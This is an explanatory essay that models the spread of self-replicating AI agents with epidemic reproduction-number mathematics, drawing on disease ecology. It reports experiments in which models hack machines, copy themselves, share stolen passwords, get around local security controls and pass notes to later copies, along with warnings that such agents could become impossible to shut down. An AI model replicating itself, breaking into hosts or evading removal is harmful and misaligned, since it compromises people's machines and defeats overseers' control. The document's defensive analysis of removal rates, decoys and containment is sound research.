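Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack another machine. The larger Qwen model had a success rate of 19 per cent against the first target. The resulting copy had a success rate of 9 per cent against a second target, and the rate at the third step was 6 per cent. The targets had different weaknesses, so these figures do not show whether the copies were less capable or the later targets were harder.

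In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread through three machines in succession, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that a chain can continue without human help, but the experimenters gave each copy only one machine to attack next, so each could cause at most one new infection.

Palisade also built a public simulator that, according to The Decoder, shows what would happen if agents could hack and spread as effectively in the real world as in the tests. Live in the Future reports that the simulator's theoretical maximum for Opus 4.6 is 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which Palisade presents as an upper bound. If growth is exponential from a single copy, the number of copies doubles every 53 minutes. Such growth can last only while the copies keep finding vulnerable machines and defenders remove very few of them.

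### Small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers examined whether small models could spread through cheap household devices. The most detailed press account is Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

In one test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B set up a server for running a language model on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, 15 Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, together ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. They produced 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of a word.

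The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and accepted connections without a password. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It ran on a separate server, because the eight machines could not run it, and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each machine it reached. No other openly available model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. The trials therefore show that a large model can install small ones on machines that require no password, but not that the small ones could continue the spread.

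At the speed of the television boxes, Anthropic estimates that setting up a new Gemma model would take 71 to 150 hours. This is enough for a rough estimate of whether groups of boxes could replace themselves. Suppose that owners clean each box at a rate of 0.02 per day, as for consumer machines in the running example, and that a group stops working when it loses any of its 15 boxes. Its removal rate is then 0.3 per day. If it sets up one new group at a time, taking D days for each, it completes an average of

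1/(exp(0.3D) − 1)

new groups. The result is 0.70 if set-up takes 71 hours and 0.18 if it takes 150 hours, so the groups would die out. For them to replace themselves at the faster speed, each box would have to stay infected for an average of 64 days. Spare boxes would improve the replicator's chances, but the estimate is generous in assuming that a single set-up is enough for all 15 boxes.

### Vulnerable hosts and missing removal

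The experimenters chose hosts that the agents could infect. In the worm runs, every machine had at least one exploitable weakness and could connect to every other. The rate of 0.39 infections per attempt therefore applies only to vulnerable hosts. If one machine in a hundred were vulnerable and the worm could not tell which, the rate would be 0.0039. The experiments do not show how often an agent would find a suitable machine on the internet.

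The missing removal rates are a more basic problem, because V has no inverse without them. Suppose a copy infects one machine every ten days and nobody removes it. It will infect ten machines in a hundred days and a hundred in a thousand, as long as it can find new ones. The number it infects in a seven-day experiment depends on the experiment's length, so it can't be an entry of K.

An experiment without removal could still show how much removal defenders need if it measured the daily infection rates between types. If every type had the same removal rate, R0 would be the dominant eigenvalue of F divided by that rate. In the four-type example that eigenvalue is about 0.12 per day, so defenders could stop the agent by keeping the mean infected lifetime of every type below about eight days.

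Removal rates can also be estimated from data on other malware, with some risk. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* relays the Anthropic researchers' comparison with Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of home routers and cameras. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when providers did not notify customers. Assuming constant rates, this means removal rates of about 0.18 and 0.10 per day.

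The researchers expect a replicator on household devices to double every few days. If it doubled every four days without removal, its infection rate would be 0.173 per day, and R0 would be 0.96 with quarantine and 1.8 without. The doubling time is a guess, and an AI agent may be easier or harder to remove than Mirai was. Still, the same laboratory result could mean that the replicator dies out or that it spreads, depending on how internet providers respond.

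### Why the average of 0.95 is meaningless

The infection trees from the worm runs seem to let us estimate infections per host without the missing lifetimes. An average of 20.4 machines became infected, or 21.4 counting the attacking machine. Dividing 20.4 infections by 21.4 hosts gives 0.95 infections per host, apparently just below the threshold of 1.

Every infected host except the first has exactly one source, so a tree of N hosts contains N − 1 infections. The average number of infections caused per host is therefore (N − 1)/N, which is below 1 for every finite tree. For a worm that has infected a million machines, the average would be 0.999999, even if the number of infected machines were still doubling every day.

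The average of 0.95 includes the newest copies, which had not yet had time to infect other machines, so it would have been below 1 no matter when the experiment ended. A shortage of targets does not explain it, because on average 12.6 of the 33 machines were still uninfected after seven days, though these included many of the most difficult ones.

The same data can produce a value well above 1. If each generation were about 1.5 times as large as the one before, five generations after the attacking machine would give a total of about 21 infected hosts. But 1.5 isn't a good estimate of R0 either, since the later generations were incomplete and infected hosts were no longer rare. Measuring the entries of K would require a much larger network in which defenders remove copies, so that experimenters could follow the early infected hosts until removal.

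### Weak devices that depend on GPU hosts

Even perfect measurements would not always produce a usable matrix, because K assumes that infected hosts act independently, so that doubling their number doubles the number of new infections. In the experiments, AI agents break this assumption in several ways.

In the design by Guan and colleagues, copies on machines without GPUs send their reasoning requests to GPU hosts, so the number of infections that such a machine causes depends on how many GPU hosts are available. The running example avoids this dependence by assuming that every consumer machine can spread the agent at its full rate.

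In that example, there are about eight infected consumer machines for each infected rented GPU on any given day. Suppose the consumer machines depend on these GPUs for reasoning, and each GPU can serve three machines at a time. Only three eighths of the consumer machines could then be active at once. Multiplying the consumer-machine column of K by 3/8 reduces R0 from 1.066 to about 0.90, so the agent would die out. The 0.90 is only a first approximation because the mix of hosts would also shift.

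If GPUs are always the scarce resource, the analyst can assign infections caused by weak devices to the GPU hosts that supplied the reasoning. If weak devices are scarce, the ordinary columns work. If the shortage moves from one to the other during an outbreak, no single matrix is correct, and the analyst should simulate how many requests each GPU can handle.

### Shared credentials

Copies of the worm also put passwords into a shared store. A password found on one machine can let a copy elsewhere break into another machine, so both copies contribute to the same infection. An analyst can still count one source per infection by always crediting the copy that installed the new one, but the estimated rates will rise as the store fills up.

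Suppose each copy makes three attempts over its lifetime, and the chance that each attempt succeeds rises from 0.3 to 0.4 as the passwords accumulate. The copy's expected number of new infections then rises from 0.9 to 1.2. A matrix estimated from the first few copies would be wrong for a larger group, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model of agents that pool discoveries.

The practical fix is to estimate K separately for different sizes of the password store and find the size at which R0 passes 1. Changing a stolen password everywhere would reduce the success rate of all copies at once, including those defenders have not found.

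### When one provider removes many copies

If a cloud provider learns to recognize an agent, it may suspend all of the agent's accounts on the same day. This can greatly change the agent's chance of survival even if each copy's expected lifetime, and therefore R0, stays the same.

Suppose every copy uses the same provider and infects 0.15 new accounts per day. Each day, there is a 0.1 chance that the provider removes all the copies in a single sweep. Each copy lasts ten days on average, so R0 is 1.5. If the copies were removed independently at the same rate, a third of outbreaks started by a single copy would survive indefinitely. With a shared sweep, none would survive, because a sweep is certain to happen eventually.

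Sweeps may also miss some copies. If sweeps arrive at a rate of s per day and each removes a fraction f of the copies, the typical daily growth rate of a large population is

b + s ln(1 − f),

where b is the infection rate. With b = 0.15, s = 0.1 and f = 0.9, this is −0.08 per day. Each copy has a removal rate of only 0.09 per day, so R0 is about 1.67 and the expected number of copies grows by about 6 per cent per day. The expected number grows only because of rare cases in which the sweeps happen to come late. In most cases the population shrinks.

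An analyst can fix the model by treating each sweep as an event that affects a whole provider and simulating how often the agent survives. An agent with copies at several providers is safer from sweeps, because copies at one provider may reinfect accounts at another. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to keep working after the loss of any subset of infected hosts, and note that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. In Anthropic's replication trials, by contrast, shutting down the one server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped further spread.

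### Agents that improve as they spread

A fixed K also assumes that later copies are no better at spreading than earlier ones. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests, in which small models could leave notes for later copies. Their success rate at setting up a language model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The 84 per cent peak probably overstates what a typical later generation can do. The gain applies to one step of replication and may not carry over to unfamiliar devices.

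If each copy makes two attempts and this step is the only obstacle, a copy without notes produces 0.9 successors and a copy with the best notes produces 1.68. The analyst can treat the two as separate types. Every successor inherits notes, so

K = [0 0; 0.9 1.68],

with copies without notes first. R0 is 1.68, even though the first copy does not replace itself on average. There is a good chance that the line dies out before it has any notes to pass on.

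This repair works if improvement stops at a known level. If agents keep finding new methods, K changes with each generation and has to be estimated again. The worm sometimes modified its own code to get around local security controls, and it exploited weaknesses made public after its language model was trained. Defenders adapt too, and an update that removes one weakness may lower the success rate of every copy.

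### Researchers' warnings and security experts' doubts

After Palisade's tests, its director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports both this warning and the doubts of Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist. O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much weaker results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also points out that sending 100 gigabytes of model weights to each new host would be very noticeable.

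O'Reilly's first objection is strong, because success and removal rates would both differ in a monitored network. Model size is an obstacle in fewer cases. In the tests by Air and colleagues, some agents downloaded weights from a public website instead of copying them from the attacking machine, though a large download could still attract attention. In the worm's design, machines without GPUs do not need the weights. Other specialists told Live Science that criminals using AI agents are a greater concern than agents acting by themselves. A criminal could also add hosts from outside or repair a failing replicator.

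Anthropic's tests led to a similar dispute. The researchers project from past progress that a model small enough for cheap devices could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, told them to spread and given them open access to the targets. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). In the same article, the computer scientist Zhengxiong Li said the possibility of a worm that could improvise troubled him, because one that needed no central service might be hard to contain.

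The projection concerns capability, which is only one part of R0. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would remove the need for an outside server, but Tom's Hardware notes that the boxes' slow speed would still be a problem. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined computing capacity of only about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU.

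The researchers are unsure what form replication would take. The possibilities they describe in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* include a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a fast model that breaks into data centres, and one that tricks people into paying for computing. Each would need its own host types and matrix. The slow form could have an R0 above 1 only if its copies lasted long enough to make up for their slow spread, so the most useful missing measurement for it is how long household devices stay infected.

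## Testing whether host types sustain spread only together

An R0 above 1 shows that a replicator can spread, but not which host types it needs. One type may be enough, or the replicator may survive only because infections pass back and forth among several types that could not sustain it separately. The difference matters when testing host types one at a time or clearing only some of them.

### The two-type condition

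Suppose that one type-1 host infects k11 hosts of its own type and k21 of type 2, while one type-2 host infects k22 of its own type and k12 of type 1. If k11 or k22 is above 1, that type can sustain spread alone. If both are below 1, R0 is above 1 exactly when

k12 × k21 > (1 − k11) × (1 − k22).

The factors on the right are the shortfalls, the amounts by which each type fails to replace itself.

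The condition comes from following chains of infection until they return to the type where they started. One type-1 host infects k11 others of its type directly. It also infects k21 type-2 hosts, and each of these starts a chain within type 2 that contains 1 + k22 + k22² + … = 1/(1 − k22) hosts. Each host in the chain infects k12 type-1 hosts. One type-1 host therefore leads to

k11 + k12k21/(1 − k22)

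others, a formula that *Structure of epidemic models* also gives. This total is the type-reproduction number, T, which can serve as a test for a reservoir. Requiring it to exceed 1 and rearranging gives the condition.

For the company with servers and laptops, the shortfalls are 0.8 and 0.5, and their product is 0.4. The cross-entries multiply to only 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the worm dies out. If each laptop infected 0.25 servers instead of 0.1, and neither type infected more of its own kind, the product of the cross-entries would be 0.45 and R0 would be about 1.04.

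If both types almost replace themselves, they need very little exchange to sustain spread together. Hastings and Botsford (2006), in *Persistence of spatial populations depends on returning home*, derived the same condition for marine animals whose larvae drift between habitats. In one of their examples, two populations that would each shrink by 10 per cent a year in isolation persist together if the product of their exchange rates exceeds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Slightly more than a tenth of a recruit per adult in each direction is enough. By contrast, a host type that receives many infections but never passes any back adds nothing to R0, because no chain of infection returns from it.

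### Testing every subset of the example matrix

With more than two types, one can test a subset by deleting the rows and columns of all the other types and finding the dominant eigenvalue of what remains. The result is the R0 of a population in which only the chosen types can carry the agent. For a single type it is the diagonal entry, so cloud accounts have 0.4, consumer machines 0.5, and rented GPUs and decentralized nodes 0.3 each. The larger subsets of the invented matrix give:

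| Host types kept | R0 |
|---|---|
| Cloud accounts, consumer machines | 0.70 |
| Cloud accounts, rented GPUs | 0.74 |
| Cloud accounts, decentralized nodes | 0.46 |
| Consumer machines, rented GPUs | 0.66 |
| Consumer machines, decentralized nodes | 0.50 |
| Rented GPUs, decentralized nodes | 0.50 |
| Cloud accounts, consumer machines, rented GPUs | 1.009 |
| Cloud accounts, consumer machines, decentralized nodes | 0.74 |
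| Cloud accounts, rented GPUs, decentralized nodes | 0.82 |
| Consumer machines, rented GPUs, decentralized nodes | 0.72 |
| All four | 1.066 |

If a laboratory released the agent on each type of host alone and then on each pair, the agent would die out in all four single-type tests and all six pair tests. Of the combinations of three types, only cloud accounts, consumer machines and rented GPUs can sustain it, and only barely.

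Hastings and Botsford's condition for three types shows where the extra spread comes from. For every chain that returns to its starting type, one multiplies the entries along the chain and divides by the shortfalls of the types it passes through. If no pair can sustain spread, the trio can do so exactly when these ratios add up to more than 1:

| Chain | Product of entries | Product of shortfalls | Ratio |
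|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud → consumer → cloud | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.200 |
| Cloud → GPU → cloud | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.357 |
| Consumer → GPU → consumer | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.171 |
| Cloud → GPU → consumer → cloud | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.054 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.257 |
| Cloud → consumer → GPU → cloud | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.048 |
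| Sum | | | 1.033 |

The three chains between pairs add up to only 0.73. The agent needs the longer chains as well, and no test of two types can reveal those. (The sum of 1.033 is a threshold test and isn't equal to R0.)

With four or more types, the formula needs extra terms to avoid counting separate pairs twice, and it can give the wrong answer if applied only to the whole set. If two pairs have no contact with each other and each has a ratio of 2, each can sustain spread alone, but the four-type condition compares a sum of 4 with a threshold of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and wrongly suggests that the infection dies out. Hastings and Botsford therefore check the smaller subsets first. Calculating eigenvalues avoids this problem, and testing can start with the largest subsets, because removing a type never raises R0 if the other entries stay the same. In the earlier example, three trios are below 1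 and together contain every pair, so the pairs need not be tested.

The trio's reproduction number is only slightly above 1. It would fall just below 1 if each rented GPU infected 0.55 consumer machines instead of 0.6. When the matrix entries are estimates, an analyst should therefore repeat the subset test on every draw of the matrix.

The test also assumes that removing one host type leaves the infection rates among the others unchanged. Hastings and Botsford make this assumption for larvae that do not choose where to settle, but an AI agent might choose its targets. Suppose no cloud accounts are available, but each infected host still causes as many infections in total, split among the remaining types in the same proportions as before. R0 would then be 1.04 instead of 0.72, and the agent would keep spreading.

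### Maintenance communities and reservoirs

Epidemiologists face the same question with infections that several animal species share. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2002) proposed terms that many later studies use. A maintenance population can sustain an infection indefinitely on its own. Populations that cannot do this separately may form a maintenance community together. A reservoir is one or more connected populations or environments that maintain the infection permanently and pass it on to a target population, the one that investigators want to protect.

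Whether a group of host types is a reservoir therefore depends on the target. If defenders want to protect decentralized nodes, the other three host types in the example are a reservoir, because the agent persists among them with a reproduction number of 1.009 and keeps reaching the nodes. If the target is consumer machines, there is no reservoir, because the reproduction number among the remaining types is only 0.82.

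Haydon and colleagues define maintenance by population size instead of R0. An infection in a small population may run out of hosts or die out by chance even if R0 is above 1. The smallest closed population in which it can persist is called the critical community size. The subset test doesn't account for population size or chance extinction. An R0 of 1.009 is technically enough to sustain spread, but in a one-type model with constant rates, about 99 per cent of introductions from a single host would still die out.

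A species' share of cases does not show whether it can sustain an infection without other species. In Zimbabwe, jackals accounted for more than a quarter of confirmed rabies cases in animals, but investigators disagreed about whether rabies could persist in jackals without repeated introductions from dogs. Haydon and colleagues suggest vaccinating dogs on a large scale, which would be a sensible first step in controlling rabies anyway. If rabies then persisted in jackals, they would need to be vaccinated too.

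Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as a "reservoir". African buffalo can maintain foot-and-mouth disease, while impala may carry it from buffalo to cattle. Haydon and colleagues would include the impala in the reservoir. Ashford's *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?* (2003) reserves the term for the system in which the infection survives indefinitely, and *Bridge hosts, a missing link for disease ecology in multi-host systems* also excludes species that only pass the infection on. The narrower definition is useful in practice because blocking transmission between species and eliminating an infection at its source require different measures.

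### Sleeping sickness in people and animals

Health services have traditionally regarded the west African form of sleeping sickness as a disease that people and tsetse flies maintain between them. In *Identifying Transmission Cycles at the Human-Animal Interface*, Funk, Nishiura and colleagues (2013) applied the subset test to that view, using field data from Bipindi in Cameroon. Earlier surveys had found 44 infections among 3,641 people, 27 among 875 domestic animals and 18 among 832 wild animals. Other researchers had used the blood inside the flies to identify the species they fed on.

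Funk and colleagues assumed that infection had reached a steady level in every species, so they could calculate the rate at which flies infected each species from the fraction of its members that were infected. A species' contribution to transmission depends mainly on the share of the flies' infections that it causes, which is proportional to its share of bites multiplied by the fraction of its members that are infected. The method does not require estimates of population sizes or of how long each species stays infected. If few hosts and flies carry the parasite, a species that causes a quarter of the flies' infections has a per-generation reproduction number of about √0.25 = 0.5.

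| Species present with the flies | Estimated R0 | 95% interval | Probability that R0 is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.2–0.7 | Below 0.01 |
| Domestic animals | 0.5 | 0.3–0.8 | Not stated |
| People and domestic animals | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | Not stated |
| Wild animals | 0.8 | 0.6–1.2 | 0.14 |
| All animals | 1.0 | 0.8–1.3 | 0.46 |
| People and all animals | 1.1 | 1.0–1.3 | Assumed |

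Because every infection passes through flies, the squares of the contributions add. People and domestic animals, at 0.5 each, together give √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.7. The overall value of 1.1 is less informative than how transmission divides among the species, since a steady infection already implies an R0 above 1 in this model. People and flies alone fall well short of sustaining the disease, but the probability that animals could sustain it without people is close to one half.

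The surveys may have missed human infections or included people whom the flies rarely bit. When Funk and colleagues assumed that only the 40 per cent of people in the two worst-affected villages were at risk and that screening found 90 per cent of infections, the probability that people alone could sustain the disease stayed below 0.01. The probability rose to 0.59 only when fewer than a fifth of those villagers were at risk.

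Random biting is a more questionable assumption. If flies bite every species at random, the method attributes many infections in a species with few cases to species with more. Fewer infections would cross between species if flies kept returning to the same one. But humans could plausibly sustain the disease alone only if a fly switched species less than once a year, and a tsetse fly lives only about a month. When Funk and colleagues used data on habitats instead, the probability that all the animals together could sustain the disease rose to 0.97, assuming that flies moved between habitat groups at a third of their biting rate.

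Several wild species also had tiny samples (one of the five mangabeys tested was infected). Researchers collected the animal data after fly control had begun. That control probably reduced infection in animals, so the analysis may understate their role. The steady-state assumption is reasonable for a slow disease with a long local history, but it would not be for an AI agent that had only recently begun to spread.

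Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Tsetse Flies (Glossina) as Vectors of Human African Trypanosomiasis* notes that treating people alone has eliminated transmission in some places. Bioko, an island in Equatorial Guinea, seemed to be one of them, but researchers later found the parasite in flies there. In simulations by Funk and colleagues, the disease usually returned to people within a year if flies switched between species more than once a year, but could take ten years or longer to return if they switched very rarely. A long absence of human cases is therefore weak evidence that no animal reservoir exists.

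*Prevalence of blood and skin trypanosomes in domestic and wild fauna*, a later survey of Bipindi and another district, found the parasite in 7.6 per cent of animals, although the test may also have detected related parasites. *Do Cryptic Reservoirs Threaten Gambiense-Sleeping Sickness Elimination?* concludes that the importance of animals is still poorly understood and may differ from place to place.

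### When an extra host type lowers R0

Adding a row and column to K cannot lower R0 if the existing entries stay the same. But a new host type can reduce those entries by absorbing infections or attempted infections that would otherwise have reached better hosts. Ecologists call a fall in transmission caused by adding a host type the dilution effect, and a rise amplification.

In the earlier mosquito example, the entries were 10 and 0.4, and R0 was 2 per generation. Suppose farmers bring in cattle that cannot carry the disease but receive half the bites. The entries fall to 5 and 0.2, and R0 falls to 1. *Assessing the introduction risk of vector-borne animal diseases for the Netherlands* makes the same adjustment by multiplying the reproduction number by the share of bites on susceptible hosts. The share must be squared for the cycle value because it affects both steps, so 4 becomes 1, not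 2. The cattle reduce R0 by less if they also help mosquitoes multiply. With twice as many mosquitoes, R0 would be 1.41.

In the running example, decentralized nodes could either amplify or dilute spread. If the infections they receive would otherwise be lost, the nodes amplify spread, raising R0 from 1.009 to 1.066. If those infections would otherwise go to the other three host types, the nodes dilute spread, lowering R0 from about 1.09 to 1.066, because each node causes only 0.8 further infections and absorbs attempts that could have reached rented GPUs. Defenders could use the same effect by setting up decoy machines. If decoys absorbed 10 per cent of successful infections of every type without running working copies, R0 would fall to 0.96. Decoys would achieve nothing if the agent could recognize them without any effort.

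Ecologists disagree about how often greater variety among host species reduces disease, an effect called dilution. The main argument for a general effect is that the species that spread an infection best are often the ones that thrive when other species disappear. *Impacts of biodiversity and biodiversity loss on zoonotic diseases* gives the example of the Pacific tree frog, which is the best host for a parasite of amphibians and the species most likely to flourish in ponds with little diversity. *The more, the healthier* (Keesing and Ostfeld, 2024) argues that meta-analyses consistently find dilution to be common. *Parasitiformes (ticks) and Acariformes (mites) vectors and their vertebrate host diversity*, a review of studies on ticks and mites, reports more mixed results, with 15 studies finding dilution and another 11 finding both dilution and the opposite effect, amplification.

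The scale of a study may explain some of the disagreement. *Measuring the shape of the biodiversity-disease relationship across systems reveals new findings* (Halliday and Rohr, 2019) analysed 205 diversity–disease relationships for 67 parasite species and found that diversity generally reduced disease locally but had a weaker effect over larger areas. However, *Effect of spatial scale and latitude on diversity–disease relationships* found no difference in this effect among three broad scales in 38 field studies.

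Chen and McFarlane (2025) argue in *Reappraisal of the Dilution and Amplification Effect Framework* that the general hypothesis is not testable as usually stated, because a net effect of zero can mean either no effect or two effects that cancel out. Western fence lizards in areas with Lyme disease feed many ticks but do not pass on the bacterium. When researchers removed lizards, the share of ticks that were infected did not change, but the density of infected ticks fell. The effect found therefore depends on how risk is measured. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2018) make the same point about mathematical models in *Quantifying the dilution effect for models in ecological epidemiology*.

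This objection is persuasive against a universal rule, but a particular system can still be tested. An analyst can estimate K with and without the extra host type, letting the other entries change as they would in reality, and compare the two values of R0. For a virus that affects red and grey squirrels, the model in *Infection dynamics in ecosystems* predicts that more grey squirrels would increase transmission in most circumstances.

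## Finding the host class that contributes most to spread

Host types that together sustain spread can contribute to it very unequally. A core group is a small share of hosts responsible for a large share of transmission. Defenders who find a core group know where to look first, but they cannot identify one just by counting infected hosts.

### The core group in gonorrhoea

In 1972 the United States began testing as many women as possible for gonorrhoea, in the belief that the disease was "everybody's problem". Hethcote and Yorke (1984), in *Gonorrhea Transmission Dynamics and Control*, argue that the case numbers contradicted this belief. About 2 million cases occurred each year among 20 million people at risk, and an infection lasted about a month, so fewer than 1 per cent had the disease at any time. Gonorrhoea leaves no immunity, so its spread can level off only if many of an infected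 person's contacts already have the disease. At 1 per cent prevalence, such contacts are too rare to limit spread, so there must have been a smaller group in which at least 20 per cent were infected. If half of all infected people belonged to this group, then at 20 per cent prevalence it would have contained about 417,000 people, or 2 per cent of those at risk.

Their chapter *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group* assumes one core member for every 50 other people. Core members have a new partner every 5 days and the others every 50 days, each infection lasts 25 days, and every encounter with an infected person transmits the disease. People choose partners in proportion to activity, so a sixth of all encounters are with core members. These assumptions give the following matrix:

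| New infections | From one core member | From one other person |
|---|---|---|
| Core members | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Other people | 4.17 | 0.42 |
| Total | 5.0 | 0.5 |

R0 is 1.25. Once the disease has settled at a steady level, core members make up 2 per cent of people and 13 per cent of cases but cause 60 per cent of infections. Both diagonal entries are below 1, so neither group could sustain the disease alone. Immunizing everyone in either group would end the disease, but immunizing the core means reaching 2 per cent of people instead of 98 per cent.

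In the model, retesting patients prevents more cases per test than testing people at random. Testing half the population each year would prevent one case for every 5.8 people tested. Retesting half of all treated patients a few weeks after treatment would prevent one for every 1.5 people retested, because people who have just had gonorrhoea are more likely to belong to the core and to have been reinfected. The American programme added retesting in 1975. Clinics that retested patients after four to six weeks found infections in about 5 to 20 per cent of them.

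Tracing infections back to their sources is another way to find the core. Core members are 13 per cent of the people who catch the disease but 60 per cent of the sources, so curing a patient's source prevents 12.3 cases, while curing someone the patient infected prevents 5.3. The advantage persists in *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population Divided into Eight Groups*, which separates men from women and infections with symptoms from those without. With its first set of parameters, 71 per cent of the women found as sources are very active, compared with 20 per cent of those found by random testing. These percentages come from a model, and Hethcote and Yorke had to choose many of its parameters indirectly. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, since it was the same for all six sets of parameters they tried.

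### How 20 per cent of hosts came to account for 80 per cent

Woolhouse, Dye and colleagues (1997), in *Heterogeneities in the transmission of infectious agents*, looked for similar concentration in ten sets of field data:

- Three recorded the number of insects per host in different households: sandflies that spread leishmaniasis among dogs in Brazil, and malaria mosquitoes in Papua New Guinea and Tanzania.
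- Five recorded how often people in Mali and Zimbabwe touched water containing the snails that carry schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms.
- Two were national surveys of new sexual partners, in the United Kingdom and France.

None of the data sets recorded who infected whom, so Woolhouse and colleagues calculated each host's contribution to R0 from its contact rate. They assumed that contact raises the chances of catching and passing on an infection equally. Under this assumption, a person with twice the average contact rate is twice as likely to become infected and infects twice as many others, so the contribution is proportional to the square of the rate. They removed the largest contributors first and recorded how far R0 fell.

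In nine data sets, removing 20 per cent of individuals or households reduced R0 by more than 80 per cent, a result that became known as the 20/80 rule. Spread was even more concentrated in the French survey, where only the 13 per cent of adults who had a new partner during the survey year contributed to it.

The rule is easier to satisfy than it sounds because contributions to R0 depend on the square of the contact rate. Suppose that 20 per cent of hosts make half of all contacts, and that hosts within each group are alike. The active hosts then have 2.5 times the average contact rate and the others 0.625 times. Their contributions are 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25 and 0.8 × 0.625² ≈ 0.31, so the active hosts account for 80 per cent of R0.

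### Why variation in activity can raise R0

Let R be the reproduction number if every host had the average activity. Now suppose that a fraction nᵢ of hosts has aᵢ times the average activity, and that activity raises both catching and passing on. Under proportionate mixing, a type-j host causes Raⱼ infections, and a fraction nᵢaᵢ of them fall on type i. The entries of K are therefore

Kᵢⱼ = R × nᵢaᵢ × aⱼ.

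Every host divides its infections among the types in the same proportions, so R0 is the average of the totals Raᵢ, weighted by the shares nᵢaᵢ:

R0 = R × (sum of nᵢaᵢ²) = R × (1 + variance of a).

The last step holds because the mean of a is 1. Hethcote and Yorke's chapter *A Refined Model for Gonorrhea Dynamics* proves that the same weighted average is the threshold in their model.

For example, let 20 per cent of hosts be 4 times as active as average and the rest a quarter as active. The active hosts receive 0.2 × 4 = 80 per cent of infections and each cause 4R. The others receive 20 per cent and each cause 0.25R. Then

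R0 = 0.8 × 4R + 0.2 × 0.25R = 3.25R.

In the gonorrhoea model, the factor is 2.125. If everyone had the average number of partners, R0 would be 0.59 and the disease would die out.

If active hosts pass on more infections but are no more likely to catch them, new infections fall on the two groups in proportion to their numbers, and R0 = 0.2 × 4R + 0.8 × 0.25R = R. The active hosts still cause 80 per cent of infections, but the variation in activity has no effect on R0. It also has no effect if active hosts are more likely to catch infections but don't pass on more, because every infected host then causes R infections.

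If relative susceptibility and relative infectiousness each average 1, R0 is R times the sum of 1 and their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance can be negative, which makes R0 smaller than R. Suppose 20 per cent of machines are 4 times as easy to infect as average, but a firewall cuts their onward spread to a quarter of the average. The other machines must then cause about 1.19R infections each to keep the average at R, and R0 is 0.44R.

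### When core hosts favour one another

If core hosts infect one another more often than proportionate mixing implies, R0 rises further. The table shows the effect of preferred mixing.

| Fraction reserved for own class | Hosts 4 and ¼ times as active: R0 as a multiple of R | Gonorrhoea model: R0 | Gonorrhoea model: R0 of the core alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 3.39 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
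| 0.5 | 3.61 | 2.95 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The effect is modest in the first example, where 80 per cent of infections reach active hosts anyway. It is large in the gonorrhoea model, where proportionate mixing sends five sixths of infections outside the core. Reserving just over 4 per cent there is enough for the core to sustain the disease by itself. Mixing can also have the opposite effect. If each class in the first example infected only the other, R0 would be √(4 × 0.25) × R = R, and the variation in activity would make no difference.

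### Lasting differences and luck

An infected host may infect many others because it belongs to an active class or simply by chance. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, describe the number of infections per case with a negative binomial distribution that has mean R0 and dispersion parameter k. A small k means that a few cases cause most infections while many cause none. They define a superspreader as a case that causes more infections than 99 per cent of cases would if all cases were equally infectious and their numbers of infections differed only by chance.

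The number of infections each machine causes can vary widely even without lasting differences between hosts. The worm with an R0 of 1.5 has identical hosts, but some owners happen to clean their machines sooner than others. With constant rates, the number of infections each machine causes has a k of 1. About 40 per cent of infected machines infect none, and the most prolific 20 per cent cause 62 per cent of infections. Nearly 5 per cent infect six or more others, which makes them superspreaders by the 2005 definition, although nobody could have identified them in advance.

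This kind of variation leaves R0 unchanged, because luck in infecting others doesn't make a machine more likely to be infected in the first place. It does affect whether an introduction survives. The probability x that a line from one host dies out satisfies

x = (1 + R0(1 − x)/k)⁻ᵏ.

With an R0 of 1.5, x is 2/3 for a k of 1, as before, and 0.93 for a k of 0.1. The more uneven replicator usually dies out, but when it does take hold, its outbreaks tend to grow very quickly.

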